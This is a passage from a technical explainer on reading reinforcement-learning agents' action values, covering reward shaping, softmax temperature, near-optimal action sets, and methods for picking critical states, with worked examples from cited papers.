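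*Potential-based reward shaping* changes the level of the values instead. Designers use it to speed up learning when the real reward comes only at the end. They choose a function Φ that scores each state, for example by how many cards the player has already got rid of. They then add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a whole game, the Φ of every state along the way enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounts match, so these terms cancel. If Φ is 0 when the game ends, only the starting state's term remains:

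$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, shaping preserves the ranking and the gaps. In the earlier hypothetical card game, the low pair, the pass and the four of a kind had values of 0.42, 0.35 and −0.20. With Φ(s) = 0.5, they become −0.08, −0.15 and −0.70. The action gap stays at 0.07 and the value spread at 0.62. But converting −0.08 into a winning chance gives 46% instead of the true 71%.

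Shaped values can rank states in the wrong order. Suppose a second position has a Φ of −0.3 and its best action has an original value of 0.10. The shaped value of that action is 0.40, far above the first position's −0.08, although the agent is less likely to win from the second position. An interpreter who knows Φ can add it back to recover the original values.

Bonuses without this form can change the ranking. A fixed bonus for each bomb raises the value of playing one relative to other actions. A small extra reward on every turn favors actions that make the game longer.

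Percentage differences are unreliable for a similar reason. In the example, the pass is 17% below the low pair before shaping and 88% below it afterwards, although the gap is 0.07 both times. Even without shaping, AlphaDou's 5% rule becomes very strict when the best value is close to zero. If the best action is worth 0.02 points, any other action has to be within 0.001 points of it to stay in consideration.

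Averaging values over many states causes a further problem. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained agents to attack simulated computer networks and plotted each action's average Q-value over the states visited at different stages of training. They interpret a widening gap between the top action and the rest as a sign that the agent has formed a stable preference. In their largest network, with 500 machines, checking whether a machine runs Windows had the highest average by episode 40.

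The action with the highest average value may be one the agent never chooses. Suppose action A is worth 10 in one state and 0 in another, action B is worth 0 and 10, and action C is worth 9 in both. C has the highest average, 9 against 5 for the others, but a greedy agent never takes it. An action's average can also be high because it came up mostly in states where all actions had high values. Counting how often each action ranks first avoids both problems, and the counts are just as easy to plot over training.

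### Turning values into probabilities

Some tools convert action values into percentages with a formula called *softmax*:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{b}e^{Q(s,b)/T}}$$

The sum runs over all the actions on the list, and T is the temperature. The percentages can look like the agent's confidence in each action, but they depend heavily on T. For DouZero's two values alone, 0.971 and 0.808, the formula gives:

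| Temperature | Play a 3 | Play a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.4% | 49.6% |
| 1 | 54% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

None of these rows describes how DouZero plays, because it would lead the 3 every time. The percentages also do not measure how likely the 3 is to be the best move. That depends on how accurate the two estimates are, which the formula does not include.

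When an agent draws its actions from softmax percentages, each percentage is the probability that the agent will take that action. *Extending a Quantum Reinforcement Learning Exploration Policy with Flags to Connect Four* (2025) samples actions this way during training. The temperature falls as the agent plays more games, so the agent explores less and takes high-valued actions more often. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) illustrates the effect of temperature with four options whose average returns are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The best option has a 64% probability at a temperature of 0.1 but only 29% at a temperature of 1, little more than an even share of 25%.

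Anyone reporting such percentages should give the formula along with the temperature, because "temperature" is used in two opposite ways. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) multiplies the values by a number β instead of dividing them by T, and calls β the temperature. A temperature of 0 then makes all actions equally likely, and a high temperature makes the agent nearly greedy. A "temperature of 10" would give DouZero's 3 a probability of 84%, not 50.4%.

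The percentages also depend on the scale of the reward. Dividing all rewards by 13, as in the Big 2 work, has the same effect as multiplying T by 13. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the percentages, because it shifts every action's value by the same amount and the shift cancels out.

The number of actions on the list also changes the percentages. At a temperature of 1, adding ten actions with a value of 0 to DouZero's two lowers the 3's percentage from 54% to 18%, although no estimate has changed. At a temperature of 0.1, the same ten actions make almost no difference.

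*Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used DouZero to prepare training data for a language model that plays Dou Dizhu. It shortened the list of legal moves by converting DouZero's values into probabilities and keeping the top actions that together made up 25% of the probability. Win-trained values should lie between −1 and 1, so at a temperature of 1 no action can be more than about 7.4 times as probable as another. In a state with 391 legal actions, reaching 25% would then take at least 17 actions, however bad most of the others were. At a much lower temperature, the same rule could leave a single action.

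SAC's reward for randomness is also part of its action values, called *soft* Q-values. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) defines a soft Q-value as the ordinary Q-value plus α times the expected *entropy*, a measure of randomness, of the policy's later choices. Suppose action A has an ordinary value of 0.50 and leads only to forced moves, with an entropy of 0. Action B has an ordinary value of 0.45 and leads to one free choice among four equally likely moves, with an entropy of about 1.39. A's soft value is always 0.50, while B's is 0.59 when α = 0.1, which ranks B first, and 0.46 when α = 0.01, which ranks A first. The paper proves that if α is small enough, the best achievable soft values keep every strict ordering of the ordinary ones. For larger α, the gap between two soft values can't be read as a difference in expected reward alone.

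### Displaying the list

A program can also show the values as colors. PolicyExplainer, the interface that Mishra and colleagues built around users' questions, draws a row of rectangles for each state, one per action. The color of each rectangle represents the action's Q-value, a border marks the best action, and hovering over a rectangle shows the exact number. In their trial with ten computer science students who were not experts in reinforcement learning, four found the Q-values for certain actions intuitive.

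One of their demonstrations uses a robot that can carry two boxes but has learned to deliver them one at a time. In one state, the robot is next to the second box and has room for it, but moves on. The display shows a "minor dip" in value for picking up the box, so the user can see that the agent values moving on only slightly more. The display is followed by an explanation, taken from the decision tree fitted to the robot's choices, that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing.

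Color is a poor way to show small gaps when the rewards are large. This robot earns 20 for each pickup, 350 for each delivery and 500 for finishing, or 1,240 in total before step penalties. On a color scale covering that range, a gap of 10 would be less than 1% of the scale and practically invisible, even though it determines the action. Printing the gap next to the color solves this.

The unit of reward also helps in reading a gap. In the taxi example that Mishra and colleagues use, each step has a reward of -1, and driving the wrong way has only a slightly lower value than driving toward the passenger. The taxi can turn around, so without a discount the mistake adds two steps, one out and one back, which makes the gap 2. That is the full loss from the mistake, though it is small compared with the reward of 20 for completing the trip.

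One of the three HIV researchers who reviewed the interface suggested showing confidence values instead of Q-values. This would require an estimate of how far each Q-value might be from the true value. Softmax percentages could be mistaken for confidence values, but they depend only on the gaps between Q-values and the temperature the designer picked.

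## When several actions are valued almost equally

A greedy agent has to take one action even when several are worth about the same. The top-action list puts that action first, so someone who reads only the first entry may look for a reason for the agent's choice when there is none.

When two actions tie for the highest value, the agent often takes the one the programmer listed first, because standard functions for finding the largest number return the first match. If "up" is listed before "right" and the two tie in most squares of a grid, the agent will go up in all of those squares, which looks like a consistent preference. Listing "right" first would reverse the pattern without changing any value, so reordering the actions is a quick way to test whether a pattern comes from ties.

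Neural networks rarely give two actions exactly the same value, but when the values are close, small errors can arbitrarily decide which action ranks first. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports that an agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest had an average gap of about 0.04 between the values of its best and second-best actions, while the average state value was about 15. An error of 0.3% in one estimate can be enough to change the top-ranked action.

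### The near-optimal set

A *near-optimal set* contains every action whose value lies within a stated tolerance ε of the best one:

$$A_\varepsilon(s)=\{a : Q(s,a)\ \ge\ \max_b Q(s,b)-\varepsilon\}$$

Suppose the player in the earlier hypothetical card game has five legal actions: a low pair (0.42), a middle pair (0.41), a high pair (0.38), a pass (0.35) and four of a kind (−0.20). The set grows with the tolerance:

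| Tolerance | Equivalent in winning chance | Near-optimal set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | Low pair |
| 0.02 | 1 point | Low and middle pairs |
| 0.05 | 2.5 points | All three pairs |
| 0.10 | 5 points | All three pairs, pass |
| 0.65 | 32.5 points | All five actions |

Any tolerance from 0.07 to just under 0.62 gives the same four actions, all of which keep the four of a kind. Asking why the agent keeps its four of a kind is therefore more useful than asking why it plays the low pair instead of the middle one.

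The tolerance should reflect how much loss matters to the reader and how accurate the estimates are. The set is also an estimate. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) defines its target set by the optimal values, which the learner does not know and must approximate with a critic's scores.

A fixed-length list of the highest-valued actions can include bad actions or leave out good ones. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) checks whether a network's move is among the top 1, 3, 5 or 10 moves of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The top three include two bad moves if a position has only one good move, and the top ten leave out two winning moves if it has twelve.

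An experiment in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agent's ranking of near-optimal actions can be unreliable. The researchers trained a DQN agent to contain a simulated wildfire by choosing which burning tile to extinguish, and had 1,600 people play the same game. Players could choose only from actions close to the agent's best, on a scale from 0 to 1. (A small random boost to the other actions sometimes let in one more.) When the allowed gap was about 0.1, players did about 30% better than people without help and 2.3% better than the agent alone. If the agent's values had been exact, nobody could have done better on average than its top choice.

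However, rescaling action values can mislead the reader. If the scale runs from the lowest to the highest value in each state, the differences between actions look as large in a state where values range from 0.500 to 0.501 as in one where they range from −1 to 1.

### How small losses add up

Each action in a near-optimal set is nearly as good as the best one if the agent plays optimally afterward, but choosing freely from the set at every step can be much worse. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two positions side by side and a discount of 0.9. In the right-hand position, moving right ends the game with a reward of 1. Moving left leads to the other position, from which the agent can come back. Going left once delays the reward by two steps, so its value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With a tolerance of 20%, the cutoff is 0.80, so "left"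 belongs to the set. But an agent that chooses "left" every time it is in the right-hand position moves back and forth forever and earns nothing.

Tang and colleagues also prove a limit on the total loss. If every choice is within ε of the best action value, the first choice loses at most ε, the next at most γε, and so on, for a total of at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the total can reach 100ε. In an undiscounted card game with 20 decisions, choosing actions within one percentage point of the best winning chance could lower the overall chance of winning by up to 20 points. The actual loss is usually smaller, since it reaches the limit only if every choice is a full ε below the best.

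An interpreter can say that an agent values four actions about equally in one state, but not that a player would do equally well by picking any of them throughout the game.

### Learning sets that allow for later choices

Tang and colleagues wanted to offer doctors several treatments, because a reward based on survival ignores side effects and patients' wishes. Their *set-valued policy* π gives a set of actions for each state. They value it by assuming that whoever chooses from the sets always makes the worst choice:

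$$V^{\pi}(s)=\min_{a\in\pi(s)}Q^{\pi}(s,a),\qquad \pi(s)=\{a: Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ge(1-\zeta)V^{*}(s)\}$$

V* is the best achievable value of the state, and ζ is the tolerance as a fraction of it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate V* with ordinary Q-learning.
2. After each action, find the actions in the next state whose current estimates reach (1 − ζ)V*.
3. Move the estimate for the action just taken toward the reward plus the discounted value of the worst of these actions. If none qualifies, use the best action, as in Q-learning.

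In the two-position example, this has no stable solution. "Left" has a value of 0.81 and qualifies when it is outside the set, but including it lowers its worst-case value to 0, so it no longer qualifies. Tang and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a unique solution if the agent can never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. Many card games meet the first condition because played cards do not return to the hand.

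Their simplest test environment is a chain of five states. Four actions lead from each state to the next and differ only in small rewards of up to 0.05, with an extra reward of 1 at the end. A version of the method that knows the environment's rules kept an average of 1.5 actions per state with a tolerance of 1%, 2.75 with 5%, and all four with 10%. Even the worst choices among all four actions earned 90.2% of the best achievable value. When two of the four actions led backward, that version did not converge with a tolerance of 20%.

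Tang and colleagues also used FrozenLake, a grid with holes in the ice, where the algorithm found several routes to the goal and stayed within its tolerance. When the tolerance was below 4%, sets built directly from optimal action values exceeded it, although they contained only slightly more actions than the algorithm's sets. With a larger tolerance, the worst choices from the sets built directly from optimal values earned less than 10% of the best achievable value.

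The clinical test used records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. With a tolerance of 5%, half of the states had more than one recommended action. Two methods of estimating a policy's value from past records gave 84.3 and 89.7 for the sets, compared with 91.6 and 92.2 for the single best actions, losses of 8% and 3%. The values for the sets were calculated by spreading the choice across the actions in each set instead of assuming the worst action was chosen. Tang and colleagues warn that such estimates have significant limitations.

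The sets often grouped similar doses, which is plausible. More surprisingly, they sometimes treated very high doses of both as equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients may be so ill that the outcome is similar either way. They also found more alternatives for healthier patients and suggest that treatment choices matter less when a patient is stable. The percentage tolerance may partly explain this difference because, like AlphaDou's 5% rule, it is stricter where values are low.

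Errors in the model of the environment can also make a set of near-optimal actions worse than it looks. *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) requires the total loss to stay within a limit under every plausible model, whichever options are chosen later. Song and Marrero applied this requirement to blood pressure treatment for about 32 million adults who had more than one admissible option. With a limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health, they could guarantee alternatives within the limit for 93.6% of these adults. When they ignored uncertainty about future blood pressure and cholesterol, their sets met the limit for only 0.2%.

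Besides the worst case, *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) uses another reasonable measure of a set's value, which gives less weight to treatments clinicians are unlikely to choose.

### Finding simpler rules

Near-ties can also make a policy look more complicated than it is. Someone who fits rules to the agent's exact choices has to account for every arbitrary choice between nearly equal actions. In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) avoid this by recording all the nearly equal actions for each state and accepting any of them as correct.

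They modified CN2, an algorithm that builds an ordered list of if-then rules. CN2 looks for rules that apply to many states and are more accurate than the same action would be across all states. The modified score for a rule is

$$\text{WRA}_{\text{set}}=\frac{\hat E}{E}\left(\frac{\hat P}{\hat E}-\frac{P}{E}\right)$$

E is the total number of recorded states, and P is the number in which the rule's action is acceptable. Ê and P̂ are the same counts, limited to the states that the rule covers. The original formula adds up positive and negative examples instead of counting states, which works only if each state has a single correct action.

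For example, suppose "right" is acceptable in 80 of 100 states, and "up" is equally good in 60 of those 80. A rule for going right covers 50 states, and "right" is acceptable in 48 of them. The rule's score is 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.80) = 0.08. Now suppose a coin toss decides which action is recorded wherever both are good, which is the case in 40 of the 48 states. On average, "right" is then the recorded action in 28 of the rule's 50 states and in 50 of all 100. The score drops to 0.5 × (0.56 − 0.50) = 0.03, although the rule is just as good.

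Coppens and colleagues demonstrate the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the top right corner and a patch of mud near the middle. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and entering the mud carries a penalty of 10. In most squares, going up and going right are equally good. Standard CN2, which received one of them at random, split the grid into several regions with different actions. The modified version produced only two rules: go right until the last column, then go up.

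These rules don't account for the mud. To correct this, Coppens and colleagues let the agent play, collected states where its action differed from the rules, and ran the rule learner again on those states. This produced seven rules, including some for going around the mud, and restored optimal performance.

Their larger test was a Mario game with six possible actions. The agent had a separate actor, so they accepted every action whose probability was at least 90% of the top action's. If the top action had a probability of 40%, the cutoff was 36%. From 50 recorded games, the method produced ten rules, seven of which chose "jump". One of the others moved Mario right when there was a brick at one position and a red coin, which earns a reward, at another. With these ten rules, Mario jumped too much to finish the level, but after refinement the rules scored about as well as the agent over 50 games.

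Coppens and colleagues add that the 90% cutoff also works directly on Q-values, but it works only if the best value is positive. If the best action has a value of −10, the cutoff is −9, so even the best action falls below it. A fixed tolerance below the best value avoids this problem.

Simpler rules can also differ from what the agent does. The two rules for the grid describe a good way to reach the goal, but the agent may go up where the rules specify right. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) use the same freedom to choose among optimal policies to prove that every maze with box-shaped obstacles has one that fits a small decision tree. For a fixed number of dimensions, the tree's depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of obstacles. A trained agent may follow a different optimal policy that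 needs a much deeper tree.

### A chess program with too many winning moves

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play chess without searching ahead. The network learned to predict Stockfish's values for 15.3 billion combinations of position and move instead of learning from its own rewards. Like a greedy agent, it chooses the move with the highest predicted value. The largest version reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people.

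The chess network trained by Ruoss and colleagues sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. They expressed values as chances of winning, divided into 128 equal bins, and gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, however many moves it took. Their conversion formula also puts any advantage of more than about 13 pawns in the top bin. Many moves in a winning position therefore had the same target value, and small differences in the network's predictions determined which one it played.

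In one game, a smaller version of the network could force checkmate in three moves with a knight check. It played a different knight check that led to checkmate in five. The network does not store a plan between turns, so on the next turn it might have switched to another winning line. Each move kept the win available, but the delay gave the program more chances to make a mistake that could lead to a draw or even a loss. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule for these positions. If the top five moves all have predicted winning chances above 99% and Stockfish confirms this, the program plays Stockfish's choice among them.

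The near-optimal set suggests that the policy chose the slower checkmate because training did not reward winning quickly. Someone reading only the top move might instead invent a strategic reason for the choice. A discount would have given the faster checkmate a higher value. With γ = 0.99 per move and a reward of 1 for winning, checkmate on the third move is worth about 0.980 and on the fifth about 0.961.

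### Different names for the same action

Sometimes values are nearly equal because the actions do the same thing. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, note that some Atari games need as few as three of the 18 joystick actions. If the fire button has no effect, "right" and "right with fire" are the same move. A top-action list might give them values of 2.31 and 2.30, followed by "left" at 1.90. The action gap between the top two entries is 0.01, but the gap between the top two distinct moves is 0.41.

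With a simulator, an interpreter can find duplicate actions by trying each action from the same saved state and comparing the rewards and next states. If chance affects the result, the interpreter must compare the probabilities of the possible next states. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimates these differences with a network that is given the states before and after a move and predicts which action the agent took. If the network cannot distinguish two actions, they probably have the same effect. The paper uses this to speed up training, but the same grouping could shorten a list of top actions. The groups must be specific to each state, since "pick up" and "wait" are equivalent only when there is nothing to pick up.

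When several actions have the same effect, the interpreter can group them and keep the highest value in each group, but has to add their probabilities together. *No Prior Mask* (2023) tests agents in a maze where the action "right" appears many times under separate names. Suppose "right" has five copies with a probability of 15% each, and "up" has a probability of 25%. "Up" is the most probable single action, but the agent goes right 75% of the time.

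Duplicate actions, like the mirror-image moves in KataGo's log, also help check accuracy, since any difference between their estimates is error. If duplicates typically differ by 0.03, a gap of 0.02 between two other actions is weak evidence of a preference. The errors may be larger than the difference between duplicates, because a mistake that affects both equally does not change that difference.

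Removing duplicate actions will not eliminate most unstable rankings. Schaul and colleagues found that most changes in the greedy action during training were not swaps between equivalent actions, even in agents that used all 18 actions.

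## Choosing which states to read

A single Atari game can contain thousands of decisions, and in most of them the choice makes little difference. An interpreter can't read the top-action list for every state and needs a rule for picking some. The most common rule is to read the states with the largest value spread, because the agent's own values imply that a bad choice there would greatly reduce its return.

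### Spread as a measure of importance

The rule comes from research on how one agent can teach another. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained agent advise a second agent that was still learning the same game. The teacher could give advice only a limited number of times, so it saved its advice for states whose importance reached a threshold:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

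Torrey and Taylor credit the formula for the value spread to Clouse, who had used it to approximate a learner's confidence. They instead calculated it from the teacher's values after training.

In Pac-Man, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. Saving advice for important states worked slightly better than using it all at the start, though in some pairings of teacher and student the difference was not statistically significant. The student improved more when the teacher gave advice only when the student was about to make a mistake. The spread in action values shows where a mistake would lose a lot of reward, but not whether the agent makes one.

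### Video summaries for people

In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) used the same formula to produce short videos of an agent's play. Their program simulates 50 games and keeps the five states with the largest spread. Each comes with a clip of 40 consecutive states, because a single state shows little of what the agent is doing. After picking a state, the program skips the next 50 states so that the clips don't overlap.

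The five clips can still show almost the same situation. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces the older state if the new one has a larger spread. A less important state can stay in the summary if it differs enough from the others.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose the one they wanted to play for them. They earned ten cents each time they chose the higher-scoring agent. The odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. If 60% of people chose correctly after watching random clips,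 2.4 times the odds would mean that 78% chose correctly with HIGHLIGHTS.

The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the advantage was significant for all three pairs of agents. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped people tell the two weakest agents apart better than plain HIGHLIGHTS did. Participants often explained their choice by pointing to a clip in which the ghosts caught the 200-game agent.

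Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In one comparison in the first experiment, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it leaves out. HIGHLIGHTS is still a common baseline, and both *From Actions to Words* (2025) and *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) use it in their user studies.

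### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people judge when to rely on a robot. They call a state *critical* if acting at random would be much worse than acting well, and they offer two ways to find such states:

$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)>t \qquad\text{or}\qquad H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))<t$$

|A| is the number of actions, H is the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's action probabilities, and t is a threshold, which differs between the two tests. The entropy test needs an agent that acts randomly when the choice doesn't matter, which SAC's training encourages. A greedy agent has zero entropy everywhere, so every state would count as critical. Even with SAC, Huang and colleagues found the action values more reliable.

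Huang and colleagues' first study used Pong and 72 participants. They put together sets of critical states by hand, some of which contained an error, and asked people how much they trusted the policy. Seeing a wrong action in a critical state lowered trust significantly. Leaving out an important state or including an unimportant one did not significantly change the ratings. This is a problem for any summary, because viewers may not notice that something is missing.

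The second study compared two trained driving policies. The better one crashed about once every 700 steps and the other about once every 640. The worse policy also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. For each policy, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps, kept the most critical 10%, sorted these into ten clusters of similar states, and showed the most critical state from each cluster. Sixty people saw either these states, random states or a one-minute drive, then said how likely they would be to take control in several new situations.

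Only people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. They also rated the worse policy as less trustworthy, but not significantly so. They were less likely than the other two groups to take control from either policy. Seeing critical states may therefore help people tell a weak policy from a better one, but also make them trust the weak policy more than they otherwise would.

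### Does a large spread mark a costly decision?

A user study can show that selected states help people judge an agent, but not that the decisions in those states are the costly ones. To test this directly, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much reward an agent loses if it acts randomly for a while. They define the *true criticality* of step t as

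$$c(t,n)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid \text{follow } \pi]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid \text{take } n \text{ random actions from } t,\ \text{then follow } \pi]$$

R is the discounted reward from step t onward. The procedure is as follows:

1. Let the agent play to step t and save the state.
2. Let it continue normally and record the reward.
3. Return to the saved state, take n random actions, let the agent continue from there, and record the reward again.
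4. Repeat step 3 at least ten times, until the average is likely to be within 0.2 of the true figure.
5. Subtract this average from the reward in step 2.

Each run covers 459 steps, because with a discount of 0.99 all later steps together carry about 1% of the total weight. One normal run is enough in step 2 because the Atari games tested are deterministic. In a card game, the interpreter would have to average over several normal runs as well.

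For a single random action, true criticality equals Huang and colleagues' difference between the highest and average values if the agent is greedy and its action values are accurate. The spread between the highest and lowest values can be the same in two states whose criticality differs. Grushin and colleagues describe two situations with 21 actions each to argue against variance as a measure. In one, the best action brings a reward of 100 and the other 20 bring −100. In the other, the rewards run evenly from −100 to 100. The spread is 200 in both, but a random action reduces the reward by about 190 on average in the first situation and only 100 in the second.

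True criticality takes too long to calculate while an agent is playing, so Grushin and colleagues use the spread as a proxy, which is quick to calculate but may not correlate with true criticality. They tested it on Pong and on Beamrider, a shooting game, with two agents for each. APE-X, a relative of DQN, has action values, so its proxy is the value spread. A3C has no action values, so its proxy is the difference between the highest and lowest log probabilities of its actions. A difference of 5 means that the most probable action is about 148 times as probable as the least probable one.

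For each agent, they measured one step in each of 1,000 games. They chose half of the steps at random and spread the other half across the range of proxy values, since high values are rare. They then calculated a *safety margin* for each proxy value. This is the largest number of random actions that, with about 95% confidence, reduces reward by no more than a chosen amount. The underlying limits held 93% to 100% of the time on cases they had set aside for checking.

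The proxy was a noisy measure of a state's importance. In many of the Beamrider states where A3C's proxy was highest, taking up to four random actions did almost no harm. In Pong, A3C's proxy seemed to underestimate the importance of states in its middle range, even though the agent won almost every point.

The margins shrank before the Beamrider agents lost their ship. With a tolerance of one unit of reward, A3C's margin averaged 9.2 random actions over whole games but 2.5 at the step before it lost the ship. For APE-X, the average fell from 4.7 to 2.0. Grushin and colleagues did not repeat this test in Pong, where their agents rarely lost a point.

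Their abstract reports that the lowest 5% of safety margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. That figure is for A3C, so it is based on probabilities, not action values. For APE-X, which does use the value spread, Grushin, Woods and colleagues had already reported a figure of 22% in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Picking 5% of steps at random would catch about 5% of losses, so the value spread is much better than chance. But someone who read only the 5% of states with the lowest margins would still miss 78% of APE-X's losses.

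Both percentages describe the step just before the ship was destroyed, when it may have been too late to prevent this. They also measure how often the proxy was in its top 5%, which is not quite the same as counting the smallest margins. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising these decisions could prevent many losses, but they did not test this.

True criticality can also miss serious mistakes, because it compares random actions with whatever the agent would have done. Suppose the agent is about to make a move that is certain to lose, with a value of −1, and a random move would have an average value of −0.5. The true criticality is −0.5, so the state ranks near the bottom. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect the proxy to stay high in such states, since the agent has usually learned from similar situations that the choice matters.

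### Ranking states without the agent's values

Some methods need only a record of play. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) fits a model that predicts a game's result from its states and actions. The model's last layer gives each time step a weight, and the steps with the largest weights count as critical.

To test this, Guo and colleagues analyzed 2,000 games that the agent had won and found the 30 time steps that were most commonly critical. They then made the agent act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. They did the same with four other methods that also predict results from recorded games. The figures are changes in the agent's win rate, in percentage points:

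| Game | Steps chosen by EDGE | Steps chosen by the other four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | −65.5 | −19.9 to −30.3 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.1 | −29.3 to −33.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −43.5 | −7.1 to −41.2 |

EDGE was far ahead in Pong. In the other two games, which involve simulated robots, its lead over the best alternative was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

None of the four alternatives uses the spread. Grushin and colleagues report that Guo and colleagues compared EDGE with a spread measure "in limited scenarios" and that EDGE did better. This is some evidence against relying on the spread, but the comparison covers too few cases to show which method is better in general.

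A step that predicts the result may come after the decision that caused it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE marked the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. The agent was already out of position, so an interpreter looking for the mistake should also read the states before the marked ones.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates methods that learn from recorded games, such as EDGE, from methods that interact with the game. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) interacts with the game. According to *RICE* (2024), it trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones wherever this leaves the final reward unchanged. The critical steps are those where the network keeps the agent's own action. Cheng and colleagues report that StateMask identifies important steps more faithfully than earlier methods.

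*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) adapts a technique programmers use to locate bugs. A program plays the game many times, replaces the agent's decisions in some states with a default action, such as repeating the previous move, and records whether each run reaches a target score. Suppose 90 of 100 runs succeed when the agent chooses its own action in a certain state, but only 40 of 100 succeed with the default. That state ranks much higher than one where the figures are 90 and 88.

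Pouget and colleagues checked the ranking by building simplified agents that follow the original policy only in the top-ranked states and use the default everywhere else. They then looked for the smallest share of states that recovered 90% of the original score:

| Game | States needed, by their ranking | States needed, by a random ranking | Moves chosen by the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
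| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% |
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% |

The last column, which refers to Pouget and colleagues' own ranking, is a useful check because some states come up much more often than others. In StarGunner, the simplified agent keeps only 40% of the states but still depends on the original policy for nearly every move. In 6 of the 23 Atari games, no simplified agent reached 90%. Pouget and colleagues attribute such failures to the number of possible states, many of which never came up while they were making the ranking.

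The choice of default action affects which states rank highly. In a grid maze, states where the agent turns ranked above states where it walks straight. This is expected if the default is to repeat the previous move, because doing so at a turn would be a mistake. With random actions as the default, the share of states needed changed by no more than ten percentage points in most games.

The results for EDGE and *Ranking Policy Decisions* can't show which method is better. Guo and colleagues measured how much random actions at a few steps hurt performance, while Pouget and colleagues measured how many decisions an agent can do without. Neither group reports a direct comparison with the other's method.

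Comparing agents by their most important states can be misleading. Pouget and colleagues found that in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, a good policy and a bad one chose the same action in 80% of the states ranked in the top tenth by importance. The two policies differed mostly in less important states. Amir and Amir suggest that summarizing the states where two agents choose different actions might be more helpful for comparing them.

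### How striking examples mislead

Choosing states by the spread in the agent's own action values misses dangers that the agent has not learned about. If a driving agent gives braking and continuing the same value at a red light, the spread is zero and the state never appears in a summary. Amir and Amir similarly note that weak agents may not recognize the states that people consider important. The spread can also be too large, since it depends on the value of the worst action, which the agent may have rarely tried and badly misjudged.

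States with large spreads also tend to show the agent at its most competent. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes clips chosen this way as representative of an agent's best performance, and argues for showing its limitations too. Amir and Amir compare their summaries to the videos that sports scouts use, which often include only successful plays. They intend their summaries to include failures, but the formula does not select for them.

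An interpreter can make a theory look stronger than it is by choosing examples that fit it. Suppose someone believes that a card-playing agent saves its high cards for the end of the game, and the agent does so in 60% of the states where it could. An interpreter who read 50 of those states would find about 30 that fit the theory. Five of them would look convincing, but a reader who saw only those five couldn't tell whether the agent saves its high cards 60% or 100% of the time. Zha and colleagues picked the DouZero games they discuss at random, which prevents them from choosing games that fit a theory, but an author can still choose moves that fit one within a random game.

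### A mixed sample

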